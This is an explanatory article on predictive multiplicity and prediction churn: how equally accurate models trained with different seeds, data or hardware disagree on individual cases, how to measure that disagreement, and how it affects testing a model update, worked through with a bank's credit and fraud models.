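# Predictive multiplicity and prediction churn: when equally accurate models disagree about the same case

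## What it means for equally accurate models to disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models for the same prediction task are about equally accurate but give conflicting predictions for the same input. A related measure, prediction churn, is the share of inputs on which two particular models give different predictions. Both arise because a dataset and a training method rarely determine a single model. A bank could train its credit model twice on the same records and get two equally accurate versions, one of which approves a loan applicant whom the other refuses.

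A classifier takes a description of a case, called the input, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "will repay" or "will default". Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and an applicant scores 0.51 under one model and 0.49 under another, the two models assign opposite labels even though their scores differ by only 0.02.

A training procedure adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the training set, a collection of examples with known labels. Each execution of the procedure, called a training run, produces one model. For a neural network, the procedure includes random choices: the starting weights, the order of the examples and often dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A number called the seed fixes these choices, but runs with the same seed can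 still produce different models. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) held the starting weights and the data order constant and got identical models on ordinary processors. On graphics processors, whose arithmetic can vary slightly from run to run, the models still disagreed on 3.7% of test images.

The training data also depends on chance. The bank's records are a sample of all the people who might have applied, and another year would have produced a different sample. Statisticians usually can't collect new samples, so they imitate them with the bootstrap. They pick records from the training set at random, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, and then retrain the model on it. Some records appear in the new set several times, and a little over a third don't appear at all. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025)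 lists bootstrap datasets and changed seeds as two ways to get equally good models.

A model's test error is the share of its predictions that are wrong on labelled examples not used in training, and its accuracy is the share that are right. In practice, "equally accurate" means equal within some tolerance. The Rashomon set, or set of near-best models, contains every model of a given kind whose error is within that tolerance of the best model's.

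### One hundred points and four classifiers

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has 100 points, each with two features, x₁ and x₂, that can be 0 or 1. Each of the four combinations of values has 25 points. A point is labelled plus if its two features differ and minus if they match.

The classifiers are linear, meaning each one multiplies the features by weights, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. On a graph, this is the same as drawing a straight line and labelling everything on one side plus and everything on the other side minus. The four groups sit at the corners of a square, with the plus groups on one diagonal and the minus groups on the other, so no straight line can separate them. A line can classify at most three corners correctly, and there are four ways to do this, each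 misclassifying a different corner.

| Group (x₁, x₂) | True label | A: plus if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 | B: plus if x₂ − x₁ > 0.5 | C: plus if x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 | D: plus if x₁ + x₂ < 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + (wrong) |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − (wrong) | + |
| (1, 0) | + | + | − (wrong) | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + (wrong) | − | − | − |

Each classifier gets 25 points wrong, so all four have 25% error. Their errors fall on different groups, so any two of them disagree wherever either one is wrong, which is 50 points. In every group, one classifier predicts differently from the other three, so no point gets the same prediction from all four. Marx and colleagues measure disagreement across a set of near-best models by discrepancy, which is 50% here, and ambiguity, which is 100%.

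Nothing went wrong in training here. All four classifiers are optimal, and more data in the same proportions would leave them tied. The way out is to change the problem, for instance by allowing a more flexible kind of model. (A majority vote of the four gets every point right, but only because this arrangement spreads the errors so neatly.)

Models rarely have exactly the same accuracy on real data, so the tolerance matters. Marx and colleagues argue for setting it above zero, because a model that is slightly less accurate on the training data may perform better in use.

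### Where the terms come from

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the oldest of the current names, the "Rashomon effect," in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). He took it from Kurosawa's film, in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. He used it for cases where many different equations reach about the same minimum error, and his concern was that they can explain the data differently. For example, an analyst who wants the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression has about 140,000 sets to choose from. Usually many of these sets fit within 1% of the best, but each gives a different account of which variables matter.

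Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, with new random starting weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Today we would call this a seed experiment, except that Breiman counted the solutions but did not report how often they disagreed about a case.

The term "churn" comes from engineering. In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, most of them at Google, considered products whose models are repeatedly replaced. Ideally, a new model would differ from the old one only where it is better. In practice, some of its corrections are offset by an equal number of new errors. These offsetting changes confuse users and make it harder to establish that the new model is an improvement. The paper calls them unnecessary churn, and defines churn as the expected percentage of inputs on which the two models differ,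 including improvements. Bhojanapalli and colleagues later used the word for differences between reruns of the same procedure on unchanged data. They also noted that Madani and colleagues had studied the same quantity in 2004 under the name "disagreement".

Marx and colleagues introduced the term "predictive multiplicity" in 2020 to describe equally accurate models that make conflicting predictions. Breiman had been concerned with which model's explanation to believe, but many models are now built only to predict, and their predictions affect people. If one model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and an equally accurate model predicts the opposite, the problem is which prediction to act on.

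The meaning of "Rashomon effect" has since broadened. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses it for the existence of many different but equally good models, however they differ. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and found that 35% dealt with conflicting predictions; others dealt with conflicting explanations, or with models that differ in fairness or complexity. A recent paper that mentions "Rashomon" may therefore not involve conflicting predictions.

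### Different insides, different predictions, different samples

Two models can have different weights, and even rely on different features, yet return the same label for every input tested. Breiman described this case. It matters to a lender who must give an applicant reasons for a refusal, because both models may refuse the applicant, one based on income and the other on past debts.

The number of near-best models is a poor guide to how often their predictions conflict. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, varying the starting weights, the data order or the dropout pattern one at a time. On the tabular datasets, varying the data order or dropout pattern usually produced more near-best models than varying the starting weights did, but those models agreed with one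 another more. A hundred runs reach only some of the near-best models, but the result is enough to support this conclusion.

Language models add a further source of confusion because the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, with no change in its weights. A language model writes by computing a probability for every candidate next token (a word or piece of a word) and then, usually, drawing one at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it take the most probable token every time, which in principle ends the variation, but in practice answers can still change. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) traced this mainly to server load. A server handles requests in batches whose size varies with load, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round, a different order can give a different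 sum.

Sampling alone can change a model's benchmark score by nearly two points. *LongR* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long documents, reports that one fixed model scored 36.23, 37.77 and 35.79 on the same test under three sampling seeds. A reader who mistook those for scores from three training runs would draw the wrong conclusion about the training method.

Retraining a language model produces a different kind of variation. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (2024) describes models that are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained language model with different seeds and perform comparably, but still conflict on the same input. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that separately trained models assign to each token. The probabilities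 converged early in training and then diverged sharply. They later partly converged again in larger models, but not in smaller ones. Sampling cannot explain these differences because the study compared the probabilities themselves, not the words drawn from them.

To tell training randomness from sampling randomness, a study has to vary both. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) crosses two training seeds with five sampling seeds in each of its settings. The average results of the two trained models differed by less than the spread that sampling produced, so anyone comparing one batch of output from each model could easily have mistaken sampling noise for an effect of training. Two training runs are too few to show that training randomness is small in general, and averages can stay the same while individual answers change.

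### How a steady average can cover changing answers

Accuracy measures how many cases a model gets right, but not which ones. Cormier and colleagues give the example of a model A with 90% accuracy and a model B with 91%. If B corrects A's mistakes on 1% of cases and matches A on the rest, churn is 1%. But with the same two accuracies, churn could be as high as 19%, if B is right on the whole 10% of cases that A gets wrong and wrong on 9% that A gets right.

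Two training runs can disagree on many cases and still have nearly the same accuracy, because the cases that only one run gets right largely cancel those that only the other gets right. For example, suppose a test set has 10,000 cases with two possible labels. Every run gets 9,000 of them right, and the other 1,000 come out right or wrong like independent coin tosses. A run will then score about 95%, with a typical deviation of only 16 cases, or 0.16 percentage points, but two runs will disagree on about 500 cases, or 5%. If the test set were ten times larger, the typical deviation would fall to about 0.05 points because the score averages over more tosses. The disagreement would stay at about 5%, because the prediction for each person whose case is uncertain would still depend on a single toss.

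Real networks behave much like this. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained an image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 91.66%, give or take 0.12 points, yet two runs typically gave different labels to about 8% of the test images. On a test set of 10,000 images, that means the number of correct answers varies by about a dozen while about 800 labels change. Some of these changes don't affect accuracy because they replace one wrong class with another. The predicted probabilities also moved substantially between runs, so the label changes were not all near-ties.

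Changing the prompt around a question has the same effect without retraining. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked language models multiple-choice medical questions using several equivalent prompts, for example with the options in a different order. Accuracy varied by roughly half a percentage point across prompts, but more than half of the questions got different answers. That figure is not comparable with the 8% for CIFAR-10 because it counts a question if any two of the prompts conflict, while churn compares one pair of models. Accuracy was also below 30%, which left far more room for answers to vary.

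Disagreement between models is also distinct from low confidence. Every near-best model might give an applicant a score of 0.55, so that they all make the same prediction with low confidence. Two near-best models can also disagree with high confidence, for example by giving the same applicant scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

### The choices a practitioner faces, in order

Some parts of a model's design are deliberate, some follow convention, and some, like the random seed, are arbitrary. Before training, the bank has to decide which of these to vary and how many models to train. Varying only the seed doesn't show how training on another year's applicants would have changed the predictions. Once the bank has two models, it needs a measure of how much they disagree and a way to judge whether a difference in their accuracy is more than chance variation between training runs.

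The bank then has to set a tolerance, which is how much worse than the best model another model can be and still count as a serious alternative. It can then ask how many applicants' outcomes depend on which near-best model it chooses, and how often retraining would reverse the decision for a particular applicant. It also has to look beyond its ordinary test data, because models that perform equally well on that data can still behave differently on applicants unlike those in its records, a condition known as underspecification.

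When the bank later wants to replace the model with a better one, it must decide how many existing answers it will allow to change. At every stage, good models will disagree about some applicants. For these cases, the bank can combine the models' answers by voting, pass the case to a loan officer or decline to decide automatically. It must also decide whether a refusal can stand when an equally good model would have approved the loan.

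## Choosing what to vary and how many models to train

The bank can produce alternative models in four ways, each of which tests something different. Retraining on the same records with new seeds shows whether a rerun would have changed an applicant's result. Retraining on bootstrap resamples shows whether another sample of past applicants would have changed it. The bank can also change the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the number of layers in a network or the learning rate (how large a step training takes when it adjusts the weights). This shows whether another competent team with the same records might have decided differently. Finally, instead of retraining, the bank can search the near-best models directly for one that reverses the decision, which shows whether any defensible model could differ.

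Seeds are the easiest thing to vary, but for some models new seeds reveal almost no disagreement. A logistic regression, a common linear model for credit scoring, usually has one best solution, and training finds it from any starting point. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a linear image classifier 100 times, each time changing one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, and no test predictions changed. With all new starting weights, pairs of models disagreed on only 0.5% of the test images. A bank that retrained such a model with new seeds could conclude that its decisions were settled, even if other lines fitted the data just as well, as in the hundred-point example. It would have to resample the data or search for those lines to find them.

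Training neural networks on different data adds less disagreement than one might expect. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, only in their data order, or in their training images. Pairs trained on separate images typically disagreed about as often as a single model was wrong, or up to 11% more often. Pairs trained on the same images disagreed 75% to 100% as often as a single model was wrong.

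In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared sources of variation in measured accuracy across five tasks. Resampling the data moved accuracy the most, and new starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. This doesn't show that new data reverses more individual predictions, because each resample also changed the test examples, and chance variation from the limited test set explains most of the movement in accuracy. They also repeated three kinds of automatic hyperparameter search 20 times each. The resulting differences in settings moved accuracy about as much as new starting weights did, so a bank that varies only the seed misses a source of similar size.

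A direct search can find models that no ordinary training run would return. It works for simple models, such as the linear classifiers that Marx and colleagues studied, but a complete search is generally infeasible for neural networks. A pool of trained networks is only a sample of the near-best models, so it will usually understate ambiguity, the share of inputs whose prediction at least one near-best model would change.

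The bank also has to decide whether to discard weak runs. It should keep every model it would have been willing to deploy if it wants to know whether a rerun would differ, but only those within its tolerance if it wants to know whether any near-best model would.

### One source at a time

Training an image classifier often involves random data augmentation, such as cropping or flipping the pictures, as well as random starting weights, data order and dropout. To measure the effect of one source of randomness, a researcher gives each source its own seed, then varies the seed for that source between runs and keeps the others fixed. The hardware also adds small rounding differences that no seed controls.

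Apicella and colleagues applied this design to starting weights, data order and dropout, and added a fourth condition in which all three varied at once. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms), and ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). For each dataset, they trained a pool of 100 models per condition at each of four batch sizes (the number of examples used for each weight update), for a total of 80 pools and 8,000 models. In each pool, they counted the models whose accuracy was within a given tolerance of the best model's, using ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then measured the share of test inputs on which at least two of those models disagreed.

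On the tabular datasets, accuracy varied most with new starting weights. For spoken letters, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 to 1.8 points with new starting weights and 0.9 to 1.2 points with new data orders. A wide spread leaves fewer models close to the best one, so varying the starting weights usually gave the smallest Rashomon sets. These sets also had the highest ambiguity, even though a larger set has more chances to contain two models that disagree about a case. When all three sources varied together, the results were close to those for starting weights alone.

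On the image datasets, the choice of source made much less difference. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 and typically stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST. A single CIFAR-10 model misclassified only about 14% of the test images, so near-best models conflicted on far more images than any one of them got wrong. Ambiguity levelled off at moderate tolerances because admitting somewhat weaker models added few new conflicts.

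The design has two weaknesses. Apicella and colleagues used a single seed for each source of randomness they held fixed, so for a given dataset the data-order and dropout pools all started from the same weights. On the waveform data, these pools averaged 83.2% to 83.9% accuracy, while pools with varied starting weights averaged 84.0% to 84.5%. The shared weights were probably slightly unlucky, and others might have produced more or less disagreement. They also used one kind of network for tables and another for images, so differences between the table and image results could come from the data or the network.

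### Why studies disagree about the main source

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that starting weights mattered most. Fixing the starting weights across five runs on CIFAR-10 reduced churn from 7.96% to 5.74%, while fixing the data order instead reduced it only to 7.87%. But Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that data order dominated and starting weights had little influence. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, held both fixed and found that the arithmetic of graphics processors alone still produced more than 80% of the spread in test loss, a measure of prediction error.

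Summers and Dinneen found no main source of disagreement. They trained 100 copies of a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for each source and for several combinations, 700 models in total. Pairs of models disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of test images, whichever source varied.

To explain this, they looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They picked one weight in the first layer at random and altered its last binary digit, a change such as −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, two networks that differed only by this change had accuracies of 41.27% and 30.85%. Both finished at about 90%. Over 100 runs, each starting with such a change, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, nearly the same as with completely new starting weights. The result also held for a small language model and a larger image classifier.

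This happens because each update depends on the current weights, so a tiny difference in the weights changes the updates that follow. The gap grows until the two networks differ as much as networks from two unrelated runs. Any source of randomness that affects the weights can start this process, so any one source alone can produce nearly the full variation.

The effects of the sources therefore overlap instead of adding up. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured this in image generators with a score that compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures. Varying only the random noise in the training objective reproduced 77% of the full spread between runs, varying only the starting weights reproduced 67%, and varying only the data order reproduced 51%, which adds up to 195%. For a language model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite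 compute* (2025) reports that varying only the starting weights gave 93% of the full spread in loss and varying only the data order gave 88%, though with only five models per condition. So Morin and Willetts's figure of 80% shows that hardware noise alone can cause most of the variation, but not that the other sources contribute only the remaining 20%.

One source of variation sometimes stands out despite the overlap, probably because training doesn't always fully amplify small differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, altered one slightly and trained both with identical randomness. Changing a single weight at the start reliably sent the copies to different solutions, but the same small changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, using larger batches and using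 wider, shallower networks all made training less sensitive, but none removed the effect. Networks that began from pre-trained weights were far less sensitive.

This could account for the pattern in Apicella and colleagues' results. Their tabular networks were shallow and trained at a learning rate of 0.001, while their image networks were trained at 0.1. If the tabular networks amplified differences only partly, the starting weights would stand out because they made the largest difference at the outset. In the image networks, the differences from every source would grow to about the same size. Nobody tested this explanation directly, and Summers and Dinneen provide some evidence against it. They varied the learning rate between 0.1 and 0.4 and saw no reduction in disagreement at the lower rates.

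The choice of measure matters too. Ganesh and colleagues measured the gap in error rates between men and women rather than disagreement about individuals. In their small networks, this gap changed widely from one pass through the data to the next because it depended heavily on the most recent updates. It rose and fell together in runs with the same data order, even when their starting weights differed. Two such runs could have the same gap and still disagree about many people, so this finding is compatible with Apicella and colleagues' finding.

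The ranking of sources matters to the bank only if it plans to control one of them, for instance by reusing the same starting weights to reduce churn. Otherwise it should vary all of them at once, as Bouthillier and colleagues recommend for comparing training methods. Training a separate pool of models for each source takes several times as much computation, and the sources' shares of the disagreement don't add up to the total.

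### What fixing the seed achieves

A seed fixes the random draws but not the rounding, which depends on the order of additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel units and can combine their results in a different order from run to run.

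The effect of hardware noise varies a great deal. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, hardware noise alone produced 10.5% disagreement, almost as much as all the sources of variation together. Bhojanapalli and colleagues got 3.7%, a little under half of their usual churn. Dufour and colleagues retrained an image generator 24 times with identical seeds. The final weights typically differed by 5% to 6%, but the spread in the score was only about a tenth of its usual size. That score summarises 50,000 pictures, so it could stay steady while individual pictures changed.

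Engineers can remove hardware noise, but Summers and Dinneen report that doing so on one machine reduced speed by about 15%. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish repeating a result on one machine from reproducing it on different hardware. The same seed produces different sequences of random numbers on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple graphics processor. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the deterministic mode of PyTorch, a widely used training library, guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform. Splitting the same job among four chips instead of two can also change the result.

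Large language model training can now be made fully reproducible. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters for 200 steps and got bit-for-bit identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips. On AMD chips, their method increased the time per step by 11.8% to 60.5% at the larger input sizes they tested.

This lets an auditor replay part of the training and check that the declared data and procedure produced the model, which makes a hidden backdoor harder to insert. It also lets the bank tell a programming error from chance variation.

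Fixing the random seed does not make an applicant's result less arbitrary. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant under seed 7 but would have approved them under seed 8. Fixing the seed at 7 guarantees the same refusal every time, but the bank still has no reason to prefer 7 to 8. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes a training method that uses the same starting weights and data order every time and removes hardware noise, so that independent runs match exactly. Performance still varied across three splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 0.012 under one way of ordering the examples and 0.031 under another. The bank should record its seeds so that it can reproduce a decision, and vary them to learn how much the decision depends on them.

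### How many models to train

The number of models to train depends on what the bank wants to measure. Measuring average churn takes only a few models, because each pair provides thousands of comparisons. Bhojanapalli and colleagues estimated churn to ±0.22 points with only five models per setting.

Estimating the share of models that count as near-best takes more models. Apicella and colleagues checked this by resampling their pools 500 times for each configuration and recalculating the share at different pool sizes. The table gives their results in percentage points.

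| Models in the pool | Standard deviation of the estimate (median configuration) | Standard deviation (75th percentile) | Median distance from the full-pool value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 75 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 1.2 |

The estimates settle gradually as the number of models grows. Ten times as many models cut the standard deviation by about two thirds, as the square-root rule predicts. With 10 models, the distance from the full-pool value is larger than random scatter would explain, probably because the best of 10 models is usually worse than the best of 100, so the cutoff is lower and a larger share of the models meets it. The last column also makes the larger pools look better than they should, because it compares resamples of 100 models with those same 100 models. Apicella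 and colleagues warn that 100 models may not be enough for other datasets or measures.

Ambiguity is one such measure, because a single model that disagrees can change it. Suppose one near-best model in 100 would approve an applicant whom the others refuse. Ten runs have a 90% chance of missing every such model, 100 runs a 37% chance and 300 runs a 5% chance. The bank needs about 3/*q* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a reversal that occurs in a share *q* of runs.

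An estimate for one person, such as self-consistency (the probability that two runs agree about that person), also needs many models. If half of all runs would approve an applicant, the share of approvals has a standard error of 16 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 points with 100. Guaranteeing a small error takes far more runs. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) gives a bound under which 5,000 retrainings keep the error for one person within 0.08 with 95% probability, on a scale from 0 (all runs agree) to 1 (runs split evenly). The typical error is several times smaller. Every model can score every applicant, so the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. By the same formula, covering 10,000 people at once takes about 17,500 runs, 3.5 times as many as for one person.

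A workable procedure for the bank is:

1. Choose the measure, and decide how large an error would change what the bank does.
2. Train 10 models with all the relevant sources varied, and calculate average churn. If that is all the bank needs, and leaving out any one model hardly changes it, stop there.
3. For one applicant's approval rate, train 0.25/*s*² models, where *s* is the largest acceptable standard error. An *s* of 0.05 requires 100 models, and an *s* of 0.02 requires 625.
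4. For ambiguity, choose the rarest reversal that would matter and train 3/*q* models. That means 60 models for reversals in 5% of runs and 300 for reversals in 1%. Count only the models within the tolerance.
5. Resample the finished pool, as Apicella and colleagues did, and add models until the scatter is smaller than the error chosen in step 1. For ambiguity, keep to the number from step 4 even if the scatter looks small, because resampling cannot reveal a kind of model that the pool lacks.
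6. Report the number of models with the result. Ambiguity from 50 models is not comparable with ambiguity from 500.

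## Measuring how much two models disagree

To calculate the churn between two models, the bank runs both on the same *n* cases and finds the share on which they disagree:

churn(A, B) = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[A(xᵢ) ≠ B(xᵢ)]

A(xᵢ) is model A's prediction for case *i*, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The formula for churn doesn't use the correct answers, so the bank can calculate churn on applications whose outcomes it won't know for years. Unlabelled cases are usually plentiful, which makes the estimate precise. If churn is 5%, the estimate's standard error is 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 0.07 points with 100,000.

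That precision applies only to the two models compared. To describe a training procedure, a researcher has to average over many pairs. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained ten models on ten bootstrap resamples and averaged churn over all 45 pairs, using the same test cases for each pair.

### The range that accuracy allows

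When two models make different predictions for the same case, at least one of them is wrong. Churn therefore can't exceed the sum of their error rates.

There is also a minimum. Suppose A makes more errors than B. Some cases must then be wrong under A and right under B, and their share must be at least the gap between the two error rates. The models disagree on all of these cases, so:

|error of A − error of B| ≤ churn ≤ error of A + error of B

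In the example from Cormier and colleagues, A has 90% accuracy and B has 91%. Their error rates are 10% and 9%, so these bounds give the range of 1% to 19%. The table shows three ways this could turn out on 1,000 cases with two possible labels.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps all of A's correct answers | 900 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 1% |
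| Errors are independent | 819 | 81 | 91 | 9 | 17.2% |
| The models share no errors | 810 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 19% |

The bounds are also a quick check on published numbers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on a range of tasks. On the CB task, they report an average accuracy of 98.8% and average agreement of 91.6%. An error rate of 1.2% allows at most 2.4% churn, but 91.6% agreement means 8.4% churn, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. Their figures for the BoolQ, WiC and COPA tasks are consistent with the bounds.

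### Wins, losses and unnecessary churn

When B replaces A, a case that only B gets right is a win and a case that only A gets right is a loss. Other papers, such as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), call these positive and negative flips. The change in accuracy is the share of wins minus the share of losses. If errors are independent, as in the middle row of the table, 81 losses cancel 81 of the 91 wins, so 162 of the 172 changes are unnecessary churn.

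With more than two classes, a change can also be neutral, when one wrong answer replaces another. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ten runs of one classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each run got about 76% of the test images right, and pairs of runs disagreed on 15.2%. Pairs disagreed on 5.9% of the images that a given run classified correctly and 44.8% of those it got wrong. That works out to losses on about 4.5% of all images, wins on another 4.5%, and a change from one wrong label to another on the remaining 6.3%.

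Losses, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, are worth counting separately because users notice when something stops working. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted them in five updates of small open language models. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of a set of programming problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those, so each update lost at least 8% of the old model's correct solutions. Both versions always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't explain the losses.

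Sheng and Lu divide losses by the number of cases the old model got right, but a loss rate can also be a share of all cases. In the bottom row of the table, the 90 losses are 10% of the cases the old model got right and 9% of all cases. Subtracting the loss rate from the gain rate gives the change in accuracy only when both are shares of all cases. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) relates losses to accuracy this way.

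### How churn makes an improvement harder to prove

Only the wins and losses, not the cases on which the two models agree, are evidence of which model is more accurate. If the models were equally accurate, each of these cases would be equally likely to be a win or a loss. Ten such cases would then include nine or more wins only 1.1% of the time, but eight or more 5.5% of the time. The usual standard accepts a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, so the new model needs at least nine wins out of ten to be judged more accurate.

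Cormier and colleagues calculated this requirement for larger samples. The last column below converts their win-loss ratios into the true share of wins the new model needs for a 95% chance of passing the test.

| Differing cases labelled | Wins needed | Losses allowed | True share of wins for a 95% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 96% |
| 100 | 59 | 41 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 473 | 55% |
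| 10,000 | 5,083 | 4,917 | 52% |

In the example with 90% and 91% accuracy, if churn is 1%, every differing case is a win, and ten labels are more than enough. If churn is 19%, only 10 of every 19 differing cases are wins, and the better model needs about 3,900 labels for a 95% chance of passing the test. Cormier and colleagues say almost 1,000 labels are needed, but the expected number of wins in 1,000 cases is 526, one short of the requirement, so the better model would fail about half the time.

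For two-label problems, the number of differing cases to label is approximately 10.8 × (churn ÷ accuracy gain)², so doubling the churn for the same gain quadruples that number.

Cormier and colleagues found that reducing churn made it easier to confirm that a new model improved on the old one. On a dataset about Twitter activity, they trained the new model to stay close to the old one's predictions, which cut churn by 30% and left accuracy at 96.1%. The chance that labelling 100 cases where the two models disagreed would confirm the improvement rose from 42% to 87%.

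### A launch decision from start to finish

Suppose the bank has a model that reviews unusual card payments and blocks the ones it predicts are fraudulent. The bank has trained a new version and must decide whether to launch it. Staff can find out whether a payment was fraudulent by calling the customer. (Loan decisions are harder to check, because the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.)

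The bank runs both models on 50,000 recent payments that neither model saw in training. They disagree on 2,000, so churn is 4%. The bank therefore knows, before checking any of the payments, that the new model's accuracy on them is within 4 percentage points of the old model's.

The bank then decides how many payments to check. An improvement of about 0.4 points would justify the launch, so the formula gives 10.8 × (4 ÷ 0.4)², or 1,080 payments. The bank chooses 1,000, drawn at random from the 2,000. It sets this number in advance because checking a few at a time and stopping at the first good result would make a false success more likely.

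The new model is right on 560 of the 1,000 payments and the old one on 440, so the new model passes the test, which requires 527 wins. The estimated gain in accuracy is (560 − 440) ÷ 1,000 × 4%, or 0.48 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.7 points. If staff had checked 1,000 payments drawn from all 50,000, the models would have disagreed on only about 40 of them, and the same improvement would have passed the test about one time in six.

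The bank still has to look at what kind of errors changed:

| Change in the decision | Fraudulent payments | Legitimate payments |
|---|---|---|
| Old model blocked, new model allows | 200 losses | 500 wins |
| Old model allowed, new model blocks | 60 wins | 240 losses |

The new model wrongly blocks 260 fewer legitimate payments but misses 140 more frauds. If a missed fraud costs the bank more than about 1.9 times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, launching the more accurate model would lose money. A missed fraud probably costs more than that, so the bank should not launch this version. The bank could make the new model block payments more readily, but that would change which payments the models disagree on, and staff would have to check a new sample.

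### Why labels mislead near a threshold

Churn counts every changed label equally, no matter how far the score moved. A soft measure compares the scores instead. The simplest is the mean absolute difference in predicted probability, which is the size of the difference between the two models' probabilities for each case, averaged over all cases.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues proposed another, called surrogate churn. It divides each model's class probabilities by that model's highest one, so that the predicted class always gets 1. It raises the results to a power α, adds up the absolute differences between the two models over all classes, halves the sum and averages over cases. In symbols:

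surrogate churn = ½ × average of Σ |(p_A ÷ max p_A)^α − (p_B ÷ max p_B)^α|

The table applies these measures to three applicants, with a decision threshold of 0.5.

| Scores under A and B | Label changes? | Absolute difference | Surrogate churn (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | yes | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | yes | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | no | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Ordinary churn counts the top two applicants equally and leaves out the third, whose score moved 20 times as far as the top applicant's. As α grows, surrogate churn approaches ordinary churn. At α = 100, surrogate churn is 0.98 for the top applicant and nearly zero for the bottom one.

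Hard and soft measures can rank datasets very differently. Prastalo and Jablonka measured both on nine chemistry datasets. Their soft measure was the symmetric KL divergence, which grows sharply when one model gives a probability very close to 0 or 1 and the other does not. The dataset on the heat stability of porous materials had the smallest divergence of the nine but the highest churn, 21.8%. A dataset on whether chemicals cause mutations had the largest divergence, nearly three times as great, but a churn of only 15.2%. The porous materials probably had high churn despite their low divergence because many of them scored close to the threshold, where a small change in score can change the label.

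Confident predictions can change too, for instance when a model relies on a misleading correlation, as *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* notes.

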